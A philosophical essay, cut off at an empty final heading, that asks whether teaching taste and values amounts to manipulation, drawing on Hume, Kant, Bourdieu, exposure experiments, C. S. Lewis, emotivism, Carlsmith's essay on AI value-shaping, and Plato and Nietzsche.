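The critics' prediction about the woman is false if she spends two years on string quartets and enjoys them less than she used to enjoy her ballads. Their advice is worth taking only if she is enough like them that their pleasure is a guide to hers, so Levinson's answer depends on Hume's assumption about human nature.

In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) asks what a person might lose by taking an ideal critic's advice. His character Oliver loves Proust, Morandi and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An Ideal Critic named Oscar tells him that a perfected sensibility would give him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Levinson worried that people who improved themselves this way would all end up with the same taste, which the philosopher Alexander Nehamas called a nightmare. Riggle wouldn't mind sharing his taste with two thousand people,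 but he thinks Oliver should fear losing his attachment to particular works, which resembles love. The painter Charles Burchfield, for example, loved the countryside around his home so much that he did not envy Italians their skies.

Oliver could accept Oscar's judgment of Mozart and still love Radiohead, much as people love their friends without thinking them the best people alive. Riggle's objection therefore leaves Hume's standard for judging works intact, but limits what a teacher may use it to justify. Even if Bach is better than whatever a fourteen-year-old already loves, the tutor has reason to add Bach rather than replace what the student loves.

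### Agreement without proof

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant gave learners more authority over their own taste than Hume did. Kant held that someone who says he likes a wine speaks only for himself, while someone who calls a poem beautiful claims that everyone ought to agree. He cannot prove this claim, because no rule lists the features that make a poem beautiful, and even a hundred admirers cannot make a reader feel pleasure in it. Kant's example is a young poet who is sure that his poem is beautiful, whatever the public or his friends say. Later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, he changes his mind of his own accord.

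It is puzzling how anyone who judges something beautiful could demand that other people share the feeling. As Riggle explains, Kant seems to answer that whoever makes such a judgment presupposes a sense common to everyone, which Kant calls "a merely ideal norm" and which a whole culture could therefore fall short of. Kant believed in this shared sense because he thought that pleasure in beauty comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, which everyone needs in order to know anything at all. A sceptic can grant that everyone has both faculties and still doubt that the same poems set them in free play in everyone.

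Kant also explains that learners can use great works as models without turning them into rules, and that they should follow these models rather than copy them. A composer who follows Bach learns how Bach went about composing and then draws on the same sources, instead of reproducing what he did.

Kant's distinction suggests a test for the music tutors, in which each pupil hears an unfamiliar piece that his tutor has never given an opinion on. If the affection tutor's pupil has learned only to please her, he can rely only on the piece's resemblance to others she has praised. The listening tutor's pupil can judge it for himself, and may disagree with his tutor.

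The British philosopher Frank Sibley described how this kind of teaching works in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). He argued that no description in non-aesthetic terms guarantees that a thing is graceful, garish or delicate, and some philosophers think the same of moral qualities. A vase may be pale, thin and gently curved, as many delicate vases are, and still be insipid rather than delicate. So a critic cannot deduce the delicacy for us. She succeeds when we see it for ourselves, and to help us she points to a curve, offers a comparison, asks us to imagine the line a little thicker, and repeats herself or waves her hands.

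Pointing differs from conditioning because the pupil can look and find nothing. But a pupil who wants to please may persuade himself that he hears what the tutor hears, and after two years of being told that a passage is profound, he may sincerely find it so. He might not be able to tell whether he has learned to perceive a quality or to imagine it. To find out, we would have to ask people the tutor has not influenced.

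### Bach and social class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that people who learn to love great art are largely learning the manners of a class. In *Distinction* (1979) he drew on 1960s questionnaires that asked people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town about their tastes in furniture, food, music, painting and photography. He used Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* to represent the most prestigious taste, Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue* middlebrow taste, and Strauss's *Blue Danube* popular taste. The Bach appealed mainly to highly educated people such as university teachers, and the Strauss to manual workers. Preferences followed level of education most closely, then family background.

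Bourdieu concluded that a cultivated home gives children an ease with art that schools mistake for natural talent. Such taste then helps the upper classes recognise one another and look down on everyone else. With Jean-Claude Passeron, he also described teaching as a form of symbolic violence. On this account, all three music tutors give their pupils a mark of social rank, which the pupils mistake for a response to Bach.

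A correlation between class and taste is not enough to establish this. Skill at calculus also goes with schooling and educated parents, but the theorems are true regardless of who learns them. Hume would expect such a correlation, since practice and comparison take time, concert tickets and perhaps a piano. If training helps people hear what is good in the *Well-Tempered Clavier*, then mainly the well educated will love it, because they get most of the training.

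The comparison with calculus is limited, though. A student from any background can learn to check a proof line by line, but only people trained to appreciate Bach can confirm that Bach rewards training, and their evidence is their own enjoyment. If nearly all of them come from one class, their agreement may reflect their shared background. Hume's examples give grounds for this suspicion. He writes that the coarsest painting would delight "a peasant or Indian", and Windsor notes that Hume's short list of masterpieces reflects Western classical sensibilities. Bourdieu's survey weakens the argument from the critics' agreement, but it does not settle whether the critics are right.

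In a thesis that weighs Hume's critics against Bourdieu, Katai adopts an idea from Nehamas and argues that critics need not create a standard of taste and can instead promote diverse interpretations and evaluations. This would make criticism more democratic, but it wouldn't entirely remove the need for a standard, because a critic who offers an interpretation invites readers to look for it in the work, and they may conclude that it isn't there.

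### Cutting's Impressionists

A survey reaches people after their upbringing has shaped them, so researchers have to control what people see or hear to separate the influence of upbringing from that of the art. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even when they don't remember doing so. They call this the mere exposure effect.

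Cutting (2003) asked whether mere exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. He took 66 works from the collection of the Impressionist painter Gustave Caillebotte and paired each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and found the 132 pictures 4,232 times in 980 books. He used these counts to estimate how likely people were to have seen each picture. Then he showed several groups between 24 and 66 of the pairs and asked which picture in each pair they liked better.

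| Viewers | Number | Choices in favour of the more published picture |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 166 | 59% |
| Faculty and graduate students | 19 | 57% |
| Children aged six to nine | 63 | 51% |
| Undergraduates a year later | 112 | 58% |
| Undergraduates after repeated showings in class | 116 | 48% |

The first group of students said they recognised fewer than three pictures in a hundred, so they were not knowingly choosing famous works. Paintings in the Musée d'Orsay did slightly better than others, but the advantage disappeared once Cutting allowed for how often books reproduced them. The students chose pictures from Caillebotte's collection over the matched ones only 47.5 per cent of the time, although he seems a candidate for one of Hume's true judges, since he bought these painters' work when many people thought it unsellable. The children's choices were not random and seemed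 to favour brighter colours, but they did not match the adults'.

The last row of the table comes from Cutting's attempt to change students' preferences. At the start of 21 classes in a perception course, he showed a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term he showed the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. When these students later chose between them, they did not prefer the more published pictures, whereas the first group of undergraduates had chosen the more published picture from the same pairs 57 per cent of the time.

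Several of Cutting's colleagues suggested that viewers might be choosing the better paintings, which authors and curators would also tend to reproduce more often. Cutting writes that he doesn't believe this "for a moment". The classroom result partly supports him, because the paintings did not get better or worse during the term, so the showings probably changed what the students liked. But the change was only nine percentage points, which leaves room for other influences. Cutting concedes that quality could play a role alongside exposure, though he prefers to explain the results by exposure alone.

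His design was poorly suited to detecting quality. Both pictures in a pair were by the same artist, from roughly the same period and of the same kind of subject, so many pairs were probably close in quality, and Hume's argument does not settle such cases. The children's judgments do not settle the matter, because the children lacked practice and comparison as well as exposure, so Hume would also expect them to judge differently from adults.

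Another of Cutting's results is harder for Hume to explain. Students who had taken art history courses favoured the more published pictures just as often as those who had not. If the adults were using trained taste to pick out better paintings, the students with more training should have picked them more often. However, only 27 of the 166 students had taken such a course, and one course may not be enough to train someone's taste.

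### Kinkade and Millais

*Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) compared painters whose reputations differ much more. Thomas Kinkade was an American painter of glowing cottages, hugely popular with the public and despised by most critics. John Everett Millais was a leading English painter of the Victorian period. Over a hundred University of Leeds students took part in the experiment, according to the university's *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* During classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. In later ratings, the group that had seen the paintings before liked Kinkade's less and Millais's more.

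If exposure were enough to produce liking, Kinkade's paintings should have become better liked as well. Hume similarly wrote that a florid and superficial beauty pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste". Seeing a painting again gives people a chance to notice what it contains, and perhaps the students found more in Millais.

Two painters are a small sample, though. Kinkade and Millais differ in colour, subject and period as well as in merit, and people might tire of sugary pictures faster for reasons unrelated to quality. As Bourdieu would have suspected, some of the students may also have learned to see pictures like Kinkade's as vulgar, so each showing gave them another chance to disapprove.

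It is also hard to choose bad paintings for such an experiment without begging the question. In a post about their work, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) recall considering the painter Armen Eloyan for a follow-up. They dropped him because they came to like his paintings more over time, and they reasoned that they would have come to like bad paintings less. But if researchers count paintings as bad only when repeated exposure makes people like them less, they can never discover that people come to like bad paintings. Kivy found a similar circle in Hume, and the remedy is similar too. Someone has to settle which paintings are bad before anyone measures the effect of exposure.

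### Eight histories of the same songs

People also tend to like what they see others liking. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured this effect using a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to the songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. This second group was divided at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so that each song's popularity could develop separately in each world.

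Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who chose without seeing the counts. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than among those participants, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity.

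These results make the test of time less convincing. An observer who knew only one of the worlds would have seen a few clear favourites and might have credited their success entirely to their quality. Likewise, we know only one history, in which Homer became a classic. Hume's contemporaries in London knew that Athens had admired Homer, and schoolmasters made many of them read him, so their agreement with Athens is weaker evidence of his merit than it would be if they had judged him independently.

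In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), 12,207 people used a similar music site on which Salganik and Watts had reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, which is roughly what Hume expected once a bad poet's vogue had passed.

The evidence suggests that something in the works makes some of them easier to like, and to go on liking, than others, while exposure and other people's opinions determine much of the rest. Kinkade's paintings did not gain from exposure, and the best songs did not stay at the bottom of the false ranking, which conditioning alone would not explain. But a few two-second showings changed which Monet people liked, and the eight worlds produced different hits, so people were not responding only to quality.

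That something may fall well short of what Hume meant by beauty. In the music market, "quality" meant whatever appealed to a mostly teenage audience, and the researchers did not require listeners to have practice or delicacy. A fourteen-year-old who finds Bach dull may be judging this sort of quality accurately. None of these experimenters taught participants what to look or listen for, as the listening tutor does.

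A fairer test of Hume would need tutors with different favourites, pupils from different classes who never meet, and music whose reputation none of the pupils knows. The results would count heavily against Bourdieu's account if the pupils came to love the same pieces whoever taught them, and against Hume's if each group came to love whatever its own tutor loved.

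## Does education become manipulation if no standard stands above the teacher?

If that test went against Hume, a relaxed sceptic might say that the tutors had passed on their tastes and harmed nobody. C. S. Lewis (1944) argued instead, in *The Abolition of Man*, that teachers who train their pupils' affections while believing that nothing really deserves affection treat those pupils as a farmer treats poultry.

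### A lesson about a waterfall

C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* began as lectures for the University of Durham. It opens with a school English textbook by two writers to whom Lewis gives the pseudonyms Gaius and Titius. They retell a story about the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who heard one tourist call a waterfall "sublime" and another call it "pretty". Coleridge agreed with the first and rejected the second with disgust. Gaius and Titius say that the man who said "sublime" seemed to be describing the waterfall but was really describing his own feelings.

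Lewis replies that the textbook gets even the feelings wrong. A person who calls a waterfall sublime feels humble rather than sublime, and a person who calls you contemptible does not feel contemptible. He worries more about the schoolboy, who will come away believing that every statement of value is about the speaker's feelings and that no such statement matters much. The textbook never makes either claim outright. The boy thinks he is doing his English homework, and ten years later he will take a side in a dispute about ethics without noticing that there is one. This complaint would stand even if the textbook's view of value were true, because it concerns how the boy acquires the view.

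Gaius and Titius also make fun of an advertisement for a cruise "where Drake of Devon sailed". They point out that the passengers will have no adventures and could rest just as well at Margate, an English seaside town. Lewis agrees that the advertisement is badly written, but he thinks their method would work equally well against Wordsworth's lines on the antiquity of London, since London's age doesn't make its inns more comfortable. He would have compared the two passages and shown pupils how they differ, which is roughly how the listening tutor teaches Bach. He says the advertisement has no effect on people with a real feeling for the sea and its history, or on people who cannot think of the Atlantic as anything but tons of cold salt water. A pupil who learns only to sneer may end up in the second group.

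### Feelings that fit their objects

Lewis argues instead that a feeling can fit or fail to fit its object. Calling the waterfall sublime means that humility is the right response to it, just as saying that a shoe fits describes the foot as well as the shoe. He thinks only this view explains Coleridge's disgust. If the second tourist had said "I feel sick", Coleridge would hardly have answered that he felt quite well. On this view, people can also find fault with their own feelings. Lewis admits that he does not enjoy the company of small children and regards this as a defect in himself, like being tone deaf.

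He uses the Chinese word *Tao*, "the Way", for the belief that some attitudes are true to the world and others false to it. He finds this belief in Plato and Aristotle, in Hindu and Confucian writings, and among Jews and Christians. An appendix collects similar moral sayings from many cultures as illustrations rather than proof. This standard is external to all human attitudes, since a thing can merit a response that nobody gives it.

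Lewis argues that nobody can do without the first principles of the Tao, though he does not try to prove them. An innovator who wants to replace traditional values with rational ones might tell us to act to preserve society. But "this will preserve society" leads to "do this" only if we ought to preserve society, and no fact about society establishes that we ought to. Instinct can't establish it either, because our instincts conflict and we need some other basis for choosing which to obey. Lewis concludes that the innovator has taken his concern for society from the Tao and has no right to discard the rest of it.

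The first half of this argument is strong. If every moral argument starts from an unproved value, the innovator needs at least one. But he need not accept all the other values that tradition hands down with it, and nothing yet shows that any of them is independent of human attitudes.

### Grown birds and the poultry-keeper

According to Lewis, teachers who reject the Tao have two options. They can strip away their pupils' sentiments, as the textbook does, or they can instil sentiments for reasons unrelated to whether those sentiments are fitting. His example is a Roman father telling his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. The father believes it, and he is giving the boy the best he has. Gaius and Titius can't believe it, because they think death is not literally sweet and "seemly" only describes what other people will think. If they taught it anyway, they would be giving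 the boy a feeling that they thought worthless to him, and that might kill him, because it would be useful to the survivors. Lewis compares the father to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the other sort of teacher to a poultry-keeper, who makes young birds "thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

The poultry-keeper differs from the other teacher in being insincere, hiding a purpose and serving someone other than the pupil. We would condemn the lesson for those faults whatever we thought about values. Lewis needs to show that a sincere and kindly teacher who recognised no Tao would still lack something, and he attempts this in his last lecture.

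Without a standard above the teacher, no norm would bind the teacher as well as the student. In the older systems, Lewis writes, the Tao prescribed both the kind of person teachers tried to produce and their motives for producing him. He then imagines a generation in which a few people, whom he calls the Conditioners, have enough command of eugenics and psychology to give all later generations whatever conscience they choose. The Conditioners know how to produce a sense of duty in others, and they must decide whether to go on producing it. Their own sense of duty can't settle this, because "Duty itself is up for trial". Once they see every value as something they can manufacture, they have only the impulses for which no one ever claimed a justification, and they will act on whichever is strongest. Lewis concludes that without a belief in objective value, all rule over other people is tyranny.

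### "I do like this; do so as well"

MacIntyre reached a similar conclusion by way of emotivism, which differs slightly from what Gaius and Titius taught. Mahon, in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, quotes the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, who held that a person who says "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing, not even about his own feelings. He might as well have written "Stealing money!!", with the exclamation marks showing his disapproval. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that "This is good" means something like "I do like this; do so as well". Lewis's joke about feeling sick does not refute Stevenson, who could say that Coleridge and the tourist disagree because each wants to change what the other admires.

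Stevenson imagined two people arguing about a public dole for the poor. They agree about all its consequences, but one is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold, so no further fact will settle the matter. The sympathetic one can still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other begins to feel for them. Stevenson called this persuasive rather than rational. Mahon reports that Stevenson also said there "need be no domineering" in such disputes, since each side may be willing to listen.

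According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacIntyre claimed that if emotivism is true, no "genuine distinction" remains between manipulative and non-manipulative relations. On his account, I respect you when I offer you reasons that you can judge for yourself by a standard that holds for both of us. Without such a standard, my reasons are only ways of moving you, and I may as well choose whichever works best. MacIntyre did not think emotivism was true, but he thought that modern people mostly behave as if it were.

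The claim is too strong. The sympathetic speaker might describe a real family and invite his opponent to meet them, or he might invent a family. An emotivist can tell these apart, because only the second involves a lie, and she can disapprove of the lie. But emotivism does put in doubt whether someone who approves of such lies is making a mistake or merely has an attitude she dislikes. That is a serious threat to the authority of the distinction between honest and dishonest persuasion, but it doesn't eliminate the distinction itself.

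MacIntyre's case is stronger for disputes that facts can't settle. Ayer admitted that when two people agree on the facts but have different basic values, argument fails and they "resort to mere abuse". In such a dispute, an emotivist can keep describing the family's hardship, but she can't claim that reason requires her opponent to care. Still, taking him to meet a hungry family is very different from insulting or bribing him.

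Philosophers still argue about whether emotivism survives MacIntyre's criticisms. *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000) defends his criticisms against more recent objections and notes that he also meant them to apply to other subjectivist theories, such as existentialism.

### What can the teacher say to Johnny?

In *Educational Authority and Manipulation*, Puolimatka (2001) applies these arguments to teaching. He thinks teachers need authority because a seven-year-old cannot yet look after herself and a class needs someone to coordinate it. He imagines a teacher who tells Johnny not to hit Susie. She might explain that learning consideration will be good for Johnny, that Susie has a right to protection, or that people in their society do not want anyone beating up their children. Puolimatka holds that the first two explanations presuppose objective values. The third does not, but in his view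 it only imposes some people's preferences on Johnny, whether they are the teacher's own or those of the group she represents.

Puolimatka argues that a culture which rejects objective values cannot justify the authority of teachers but cannot run schools without it, and so tends to exercise it in secret. He says he is not trying to prove that such values exist. He borrows an example from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. The teacher of the past told John to do something or be punished, and John could at least argue with the order. Today's teacher says she is sure he will like doing it, and John gathers that a child who doesn't like it is not normal. Puolimatka finds support in Michel Foucault's account of how ideas of the normal are used to control people.

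### The argument in steps

We can restate the reasoning that Lewis and Puolimatka share as follows.

1. To educate a pupil's preferences is to change them in ways that the pupil's present preferences cannot justify.
2. Either a standard that the teacher does not set justifies the change, or the change merely serves the preferences of the teacher or the people she represents.
3. To change people's preferences merely to suit someone else's preferences is to manipulate them.
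4. A standard that the teacher does not set must be independent of all human attitudes, because any other standard is only somebody's preferences.
5. Therefore, if no standard is independent of all human attitudes, educating preferences is always manipulation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. MacIntyre would probably reject the fourth. Puolimatka himself complains that MacIntyre ties the virtues to practices and has no independent notion of goodness.

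The first premise is mostly true. An adult who enrols in an opera course to learn to love it already wants her preferences to change, but a small child rarely does, and neither does a fourteen-year-old who is bored by Bach.

The second premise leaves out some possibilities. Some philosophers would judge the change by whether the pupil later approves of it, and a teacher may also act for the sake of a third person. Susie's wish not to be hit again is a human attitude, but the teacher did not create it, and society's demands are not her only reason for speaking up for it. If she says to Johnny, "Look, she's crying", she is pointing to something he can see for himself. Puolimatka would ask why Susie's wishes should matter to Johnny. That is a fair question, but drawing his attention to her tears does not manipulate him.

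### From "not the teacher's" to "nobody's"

The largest jump in the argument is at the fourth premise, and Puolimatka's definitions make it harder to notice. He first describes an objective theory of value as one on which a good life does not consist solely in pleasure or in getting what one wants. He then connects this with moral realism, on which moral truth does not depend on what anybody approves of or desires. These are very different claims. One could believe that friendship would improve the life of a hermit who has never wanted friends, and explain this by what people generally come to care about once they have friends. This view would fit the first description but not the second.

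Lewis himself supplies a good counterexample. To show that the Tao can develop, he contrasts a theorist who would alter a language's spelling and idiom for commercial convenience with a great poet who grew up with the language and so changes it in its own spirit. The poet and the schoolteacher who corrects "she go" both answer to standards they did not set, and the teacher would be wrong to teach "she go" as standard English. Yet English grammar would not exist without English speakers, whose usage determines its rules. Those rules are external to the teacher's will but not to all human attitudes. The same is true of the standards of chess and fugue-writing, and of Hume's agreement of good judges.

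A defender of Lewis can reply that speakers of English could not all be wrong about their plurals, whereas the Romans could all have been wrong about dying for Rome. If Roman opinion alone made such a death seemly, the father would be passing on a norm he did not set, but his son would still be dying for other people's preferences. This is what Puolimatka means when he says that "we" can manipulate a child as easily as "I" can. He is right that a teacher does not disprove manipulation by showing that her whole society agrees with her.

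But he is right about some lessons more than others. A student risks little by learning a grammar but may die for a code of honour. The standards of music seem enough to make the listening tutor's lessons more than an expression of her own will, while the customs of Rome seem too little to justify teaching a boy to die. There are also many standards between the opinion of one city and a value that would hold whatever anyone felt. The argument must rule these out, and neither Lewis nor Puolimatka does so.

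### Is it manipulation to pass on what one likes?

A father who supports Cardiff City might take his five-year-old daughter to matches because he would like company. He does not think Cardiff deserves her love more than its rival Swansea does, so he is shaping her preferences to suit his own, without any standard for judging football clubs. Most people would not call this manipulation if he were open about it and she could stay at home when she liked, but they would if he sulked whenever she missed a match or told her that Swansea supporters were thieves. Only his methods differ between the two cases, since he has no standard in either.

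The third premise is about changing preferences *merely* to suit someone else, and a defender might say that this excludes the football father, who also wants his daughter to enjoy herself. That reading makes the third premise more plausible but undermines the second. If "merely" means "without regard for the pupil", a teacher who believes in no objective standard need not be serving *merely* her own preferences, because she can care about the pupil too. The argument works only if "merely" has the same meaning in both premises, and no single meaning makes both true.

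The football father's motive is harmless partly because so little is at stake. A father who raised his daughter to want nothing except to run his shop would have wronged her even if he had told her openly what he was doing. So a teacher's preferences can be a bad basis for teaching even when he tricks no one. We might call that exploitation or selfishness, but calling it manipulation confuses it with trickery.

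### Tricking a pupil into loving the good

Suppose the objective standard exists, so that honesty is good whatever anyone thinks, and a headmaster knows this. He forges a letter in which a boy's dead grandfather begs him never to tell a lie. The boy treasures the letter and grows up loving honesty, so he loves something that really is good. The headmaster has still deceived him, and most people would call that manipulation. Similarly, the affection tutor's coldness would be no fairer to her pupil if Bach's greatness were an objective fact.

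Believing in an objective standard does not make people argue honestly, either. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore taught that goodness is a real property, which we recognise by intuition. Mahon, following MacIntyre, repeats the economist John Maynard Keynes's recollection that when Moore's friends disputed what was good, those who sounded most certain won. Moore would gasp in disbelief, and the writer Lytton Strachey would fall grimly silent. MacIntyre tells the story to suggest that they were only expressing preferences while claiming to perceive a property. It also shows that people who sincerely believe in objective goodness can browbeat one another, particularly when they have no agreed way of checking who has perceived it.

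Lewis could object to the forged letter because he counts good faith among the duties of the Tao. But then the Tao has to govern both what teachers teach and how they teach it, and a duty about one does not follow from a duty about the other. Someone who doubts that the Tao exists can also keep the rule against forging letters.

### Unjustified or unscrupulous?

Lewis's claim that the Conditioners have no justification for what they do is separate from his claim that they will do it badly. He does not assume that they will be bad men. He is inclined to think that they will hate the people they condition, out of envy, but he calls this "a mere conjecture". He insists only that if they do not judge benevolence to be good, they have no ground for strengthening their benevolent impulses rather than their other impulses, and everyone's happiness would then depend on luck.

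A teacher can lack a justification for what she teaches without manipulating her pupils. If she makes her class memorise an out-of-date list of county towns, and can give no good reason for it, she is wasting their time but not tricking them. A teacher's theory of value is also a poor guide to how she will treat her pupils, if Lewis is right that trained feelings govern our conduct more reliably than theories do. He says that he would rather play cards with a sceptic who had grown up believing that a gentleman does not cheat than with a blameless moral philosopher who had grown up among card-sharpers. He even says that Gaius and Titius hate propaganda because they "are better than their principles".

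Lewis might answer that decent habits will not last many generations after people stop believing in what supported them. That could be true, but it is a prediction about history and does not follow from the logic of the Conditioners' position. He also doubts that any man who stepped outside traditional morality and gained power has ever used that power benevolently. To test this, we would have to decide who had stepped outside traditional morality without treating their cruelty as evidence that they had.

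Puolimatka's claim that relativism leads to hidden control is also a prediction. He supports it with Fromm's and Foucault's theories but does not compare schools whose teachers believe in objective values with schools whose teachers don't. People who believe in objective values have recommended such pressure too. Locke, for example, recommended using children's dread of disgrace. Lewis himself thanks real mothers, nurses and children for frustrating the educational schemes of Plato and Locke, neither of whom had rejected the Tao.

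### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith's 2024 philosophical essay *On the abolition of man* considers Lewis's argument in the context of artificial intelligence. AI alignment researchers try to give AI systems the values people intend them to have, and many of these researchers doubt that values are objective. If such systems come to steer the future, the people who shape them will be in something like the Conditioners' position. Carlsmith asks whether that would make those people tyrants.

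He concedes that new tools often let some people dominate others, and he doesn't rule out moral realism. He thinks the strongest objection to moral realism is that we seem to have no way of knowing moral facts, but a similar puzzle arises about mathematics. If there is a Tao, it would be very important not to lose sight of it, and it could give those who shape other people's values a kind of authority that anti-realists find harder to claim.

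Carlsmith also grants that anti-realists have trouble distinguishing moral teaching from conditioning. They could limit themselves to showing people what follows from values those people already hold, but a small child holds few settled values. Parents deciding whether to teach their child to share cannot first find out whether the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, because there may be no answer yet. Carlsmith thinks that a child's values are partly still to be shaped by others, and that adults' values are too, to some extent. If Lewis is right, anti-realists would have to give up ordinary parenting, friendship and art as well as eugenics.

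His first objection is to the form of the argument. "Unless values are objective, we are tyrants" may make us hope that values are objective, but it gives no evidence that they are. If they are not, believing in them would free nobody, and rulers who wrongly thought themselves legitimate would be harder to correct. Defenders of Lewis can answer that nearly everyone believes some teachers are not tyrants, and that if only objective values could make this belief true, we have some reason to believe in objective values. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends entirely on the claim that nothing else could make the belief true, and a determined sceptic could give up the belief that any teacher is innocent.

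In Carlsmith's main example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. You can divert it to a second button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very glad to be alive. You choose Bob because you prefer his values. Carlsmith denies that you have enslaved Bob, because you did not break into Alice's house and alter her brain, and there was no earlier Bob whose wishes you overrode.

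Carlsmith then adds a machine that can make either paperclips or joy and that will go to whomever you create. You know that Bob will choose joy, so by creating him you settle in advance how he will use the machine. Lewis thought that later generations would be weaker if an earlier one had "pre-ordained" how they would use their machines. Carlsmith replies that Bob can think for as long as he likes, that nobody is forcing him, and that he could choose paperclips if he wanted to, but he doesn't want to. Carlsmith also argues that if you learned a powerful being had created you because you would pursue your current goals, you could still quit your job and join the circus, since your brain and circumstances would be the same as before you found out. This is compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes fully explain it. If it is correct, the maker's freedom to choose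 whom to create does not reduce Bob's freedom.

Carlsmith also rejects the claim that Conditioners would have nothing left to judge by. They could decide not to make people love cruelty instead of joy, because they themselves love joy and do not want a cruel world. People can hold a value today even if they could change it tomorrow, just as we can talk about dogs even though we could redefine the word "dog".

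Carlsmith does not think any of this makes every kind of influence acceptable. It matters to him whether people consent, understand what they are getting into, and are free to refuse. He is happy for others to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain directly, as engineers adjust an AI system during training. He thinks realists need these rules just as much, since even if there are true values, nobody is entitled to brainwash people into holding them. He does allow exceptions, and thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. The justification is that the Nazi is about to commit murder, so it would not extend to a law-abiding woman who stacks boxes of paperclips in her backyard.

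Carlsmith acknowledges that the example of Bob has limits. Engineers who train an AI system keep altering something that may already have values, so they may be closer to rewiring Alice than to creating Bob. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself could also be a tyrant without changing anyone's mind. Schools raise the same difficulty as training. A fourteen-year-old who dislikes Bach already has preferences, so she is like Alice. A newborn is more like Bob, and there is no particular age at which a child changes from one to the other.

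### Barbara and the shirts

A defender of Lewis can accept that Bob is free and still ask what entitled his maker to choose his desires. Suppose you instead created Barbara to love ironing your shirts. She is delighted to exist, she can think for as long as she likes, and nobody threatens her. By Carlsmith's reasoning she is as free as Bob, yet many people would feel that you had done something shabby. Her gratitude wouldn't justify what you did, because you chose that too, and Bob's gratitude is no better as evidence. The natural explanation for that feeling is that joy is worth loving and your shirts are not, which is what Lewis meant by feelings that fit their objects.

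Carlsmith replies that Barbara's desires serve her maker, while Bob's make his own life good, and that people who care about others will mind this difference whether or not it matters objectively. He holds that a naturalist can in principle give any verdict that Lewis expects from the Tao. But the dictator has his own values, and his loyal copies share them. Carlsmith can oppose him and explain why, but he cannot say that the dictator is mistaken by a standard that binds them both. Lewis thought that without such a standard there was only a contest of wills.

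It is less clear what the standard would do in that contest, since the dictator could ignore the Tao as easily as he ignores his critics. Lewis also has to rely on feelings that his own upbringing gave him, because he holds that only people with the right training can recognise the Tao, and he forbids anyone to ask for its credentials. But he can say more easily than Carlsmith that everybody, including the wisest teachers, might love the wrong thing. Even if every Roman said that it was sweet to die for Rome, a Roman father who believed this would have a reason to wonder whether it was. An anti-realist father would have to ask instead whether he would still say so after seeing a battlefield, which might be the more useful question for the boy.

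## Is all teaching an exercise of power?

Lewis warned that teaching might become a contest of wills. Other writers have thought that it always was one, whatever teachers believed about the Tao, and that appealing to a standard is one way of winning. The idea goes back to Plato, who has two of Socrates's opponents argue for it.

### Sheep and lion cubs

In the first book of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a visiting teacher of rhetoric, says that justice is whatever benefits the stronger. He argues that every government, whether a democracy or a tyranny, makes laws for its own benefit and tells its subjects that it is just to obey them. Socrates objects that a doctor's skill serves the patient, so a ruler's skill should serve the ruled. Thrasymachus asks whether Socrates thinks shepherds fatten sheep for the good of the sheep. Lewis's poultry-keeper is a teacher gone wrong, whereas Thrasymachus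 thinks people in authority normally use those in their charge for their own ends.

Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias*, says instead that the weak, who are the majority, make the laws because they fear the few who could outdo them. They take the strongest people young, like lion cubs, and tame them by repeating that it is fair and fine to have no more than anyone else.

Neither Thrasymachus nor Callicles thinks that power is all there is. Thrasymachus thinks the subjects who revere the law are fools, which they can be only if there is a fact about who benefits. Callicles believes in a natural justice that human laws violate, so he appeals to a standard external to his culture, much as Lewis does. Socrates points out that the many together are stronger than any one man, which on Callicles' view would give them a natural right to impose equality. Callicles then has to explain that by "stronger"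 he meant wiser and braver.

Friedrich Nietzsche gave a historical account of morality that resembles Callicles's story. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he argued that ancient nobles called themselves good, and that the people they oppressed took revenge by calling the nobles evil and their own meekness good. He argued that human beings became able to keep promises only because centuries of cruel punishment had given them a memory. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), he wrote that moralists who claimed to improve mankind had either tamed people, as a menagerie tames a beast, or bred a particular type of person, always by immoral means.

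If Nietzsche is right, a guilty conscience is evidence of how our ancestors were punished and may not be evidence of right and wrong at all. But he also warned that we can't infer a custom's present purpose or value from its origin. People might have first kept promises out of terror and still be better off for keeping them. Nietzsche himself asked whether each morality had helped people flourish or held them back, and that question makes sense only if some ways of living are better than others.

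### The cultural arbitrary

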